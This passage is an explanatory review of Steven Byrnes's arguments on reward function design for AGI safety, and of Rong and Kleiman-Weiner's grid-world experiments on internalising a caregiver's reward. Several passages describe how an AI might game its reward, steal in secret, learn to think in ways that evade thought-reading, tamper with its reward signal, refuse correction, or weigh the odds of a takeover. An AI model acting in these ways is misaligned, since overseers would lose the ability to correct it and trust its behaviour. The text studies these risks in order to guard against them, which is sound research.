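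In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the old problems with misspecified rewards will return because reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton could reply that a language model inside the reward network would recognise that a paint shaker does not make anybody fitter. Byrnes answers that putting a learning system inside the reward function changes how an agent games it but does not prevent the gaming. The over-optimisation of reward models for text supports him, since those models also processed language.

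### Reward as brains may compute it

Byrnes wants researchers to build a field of reward function design, with the human brain as a main source of ideas. In his account, a small innate system, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the reward. Pain is bad, for example, and eating when hungry is good. A much larger system, which includes the cortex, learns what leads to these rewards. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this counts as reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

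A reward function can be a short piece of code and still have a large effect on what an agent learns to do. If a designer swaps the rewards for winning and losing, a board-game program becomes an expert at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes only a few paragraphs to what the reward should be. He finds a similar gap in the neuroscience closest to AI, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward much more than how it computes reward.

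He sees kind people as evidence that a good reward function exists. Current language models also mostly behave kindly, but he attributes this to the human text they learned to imitate. An agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning would lack that foundation, so its reward would have to make kindness worthwhile in itself.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) collects Byrnes's ideas on the subject and explains why he thinks the usual rewards cannot do this. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A behaviourist penalty for stealing applies only when the agent is caught, so the agent can learn to steal in secret. The step counts and user feedback in the fitness example are behaviourist, as are nearly all the rewards in the research literature. Curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

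Byrnes believes that human social rewards also depend on thoughts. Someone who imagines a friend's approval feels a little pride at once, even if the friend never finds out. He uses a large spider to explain how this might work. An innate detector can recognise a spider in view and send a negative reward. The brain extends this alarm to the belief that a spider is nearby, so the belief itself brings a negative reward, even when your eyes are closed.

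Byrnes proposes a similar mechanism for compassion. Innate circuits respond to faces and voices, and they train a model that recognises the presence of other people. The model learns only while someone is there, but at other times it still responds to thoughts about people and triggers real rewards. A person therefore doesn't unlearn compassion just because harming an absent friend has no consequences. He says he would refuse to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if no one would ever know.

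Building such a reward into an AI would mean reading its thoughts and using the result in training. The AI might then learn to think in ways that the reading misses. Byrnes takes this risk seriously and compares it to how people shut others out when feeling for them has become too hard. He thinks human brains limit the problem well enough that it is too early to call it unsolvable.

One commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes a reward that would not require reading thoughts. The agent would value a payment of x at

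u = 1 − exp(−αx)

This is a risk-averse curve like the square root, but it never reaches 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a guaranteed $200 is worth 0.86, which is more than an 80 per cent chance of unlimited wealth. An agent with these preferences would rather do its job for $200 than attempt a takeover with those odds. The scheme works only if training produces such an agent, though the commenter describes it as impossible to hack. In reply to a different suggestion, Byrnes stressed that a reward function is separate from the motives it produces, as the cheese-seeking maze agents illustrate.

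### Searching for the reward, or inferring it

Another commenter asked whether a search could find a good reward by simulating many agents that live together. Byrnes agrees that some settings would need trial and error, because people with extremely strong or weak innate drives tend to have serious psychological problems. But a search can succeed only if at least one of its candidates is good, and he thinks finding such a set requires new theory. A simulated society might also produce agents that feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.

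Byrnes counts inverse reinforcement learning, which seems to avoid the search, among the useful ideas in the field, but he doubts that it solves the problems he worries about most. He also has doubts about its cooperative version, in which the agent is unsure what a person wants and learns it by working with them. He gave his reasons briefly in a comment and said he was not fully confident in them.

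His first reason concerns what the inferred reward refers to. In the mouse studies, the researchers had listed the places in the maze in advance, so a high reward at the port had a clear meaning. When an agent builds its own model of the world from scratch, no part of that model is labelled "human" or "what this human wants", so a designer would have to find those parts before attaching a reward to them.

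He also worries that the agent might tamper with the reward signal after it has learned a reward. Once it has learned all it can about a person's wishes, it might also have no further reason to accept correction, because it deferred to the person only as a source of information. He suspects that these methods would be incompatible with the powerful, brain-like learning he expects.

Finally, Byrnes is not convinced that an agent is much safer if it learns what somebody wants at the moment and then wants the same thing. Understanding a person's wishes is not enough; he notes that hunters use their understanding of an animal's wishes to kill it. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further by giving the agent the inferred reward as its own, but a powerful agent that adopted a person's wish to get fitter could still force them to exercise, as in his first example.

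### Byrnes's position in December 2026

Byrnes (2026) restates his view of the danger in *My AGI safety research*, with only minor changes from the year before. He still thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. In the *My AGI safety research* review of December 2025, he also wrote that someone will eventually copy or reinvent the algorithm.

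His case about rewards does not depend entirely on this prediction. *Reward Function Design* also applies the argument about secret theft to future language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He thinks a reward function he would trust probably exists, but he has not offered one. His 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, says that trying to apply neuroscience to alignment that year was like wading through waist-deep mud, after much faster progress on the neuroscience itself.

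### Learning a caregiver's reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a simple agent that learns a social reward only while someone is present, much as Byrnes proposes for compassion. They started from the observation that children keep following their caregivers' values when the caregivers are away. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would stop once it no longer received the reward.

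The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing a green square and three obstacles, all in random positions. It can turn on the spot or go forward, and each forward move reduces its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 for reaching the green square. Reaching the square in four forward moves therefore earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the ordinary agent's performance quickly fell to zero. It had responded correctly to its reward, since staying put was now the best policy.

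A second agent also trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. It learned from

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s the caregiver's reward and R_i the network's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction replaces the real reward as soon as the caregiver leaves. This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver stayed.

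The internal reward also helped in harder mazes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and then let them practise with five, using only the internal reward. These agents did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's true reward, though with only ten runs per group a small difference could have gone undetected. The policy has to find a new route in the harder mazes, but the reward network has the easier task of recognising a step onto the green square, which looks much the same however many obstacles there are.

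The agent needed enough experience with the caregiver. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward network on a twelfth of the data, the internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to go round in loops that the network wrongly rewarded, and without the caregiver nothing corrected the mistake. Even a small error can encourage looping, because a false reward of 0.05 for an ordinary forward move is larger than the penalty for making it.

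With an internal reward, the agent has nobody to manipulate for a better reward once the caregiver has gone, but nobody can repair the reward either. Silver and Sutton's design keeps a person involved, so the person can still repair the reward and the agent can still manipulate the person. We cannot tell from the grid whether manipulation or an unrepairable reward is the greater risk, because its caregiver follows a fixed rule and the agent has no way to influence or deceive it.

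In a final experiment, the caregiver rewards the agent when a second player reaches the green square. A boulder blocks that player's path, but the agent can move it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that their model internalises this helpful behaviour too. The internal reward still depends only on the visible grid and the agent's action, not on the agent's reason for helping, so it is behaviourist in Byrnes's sense.
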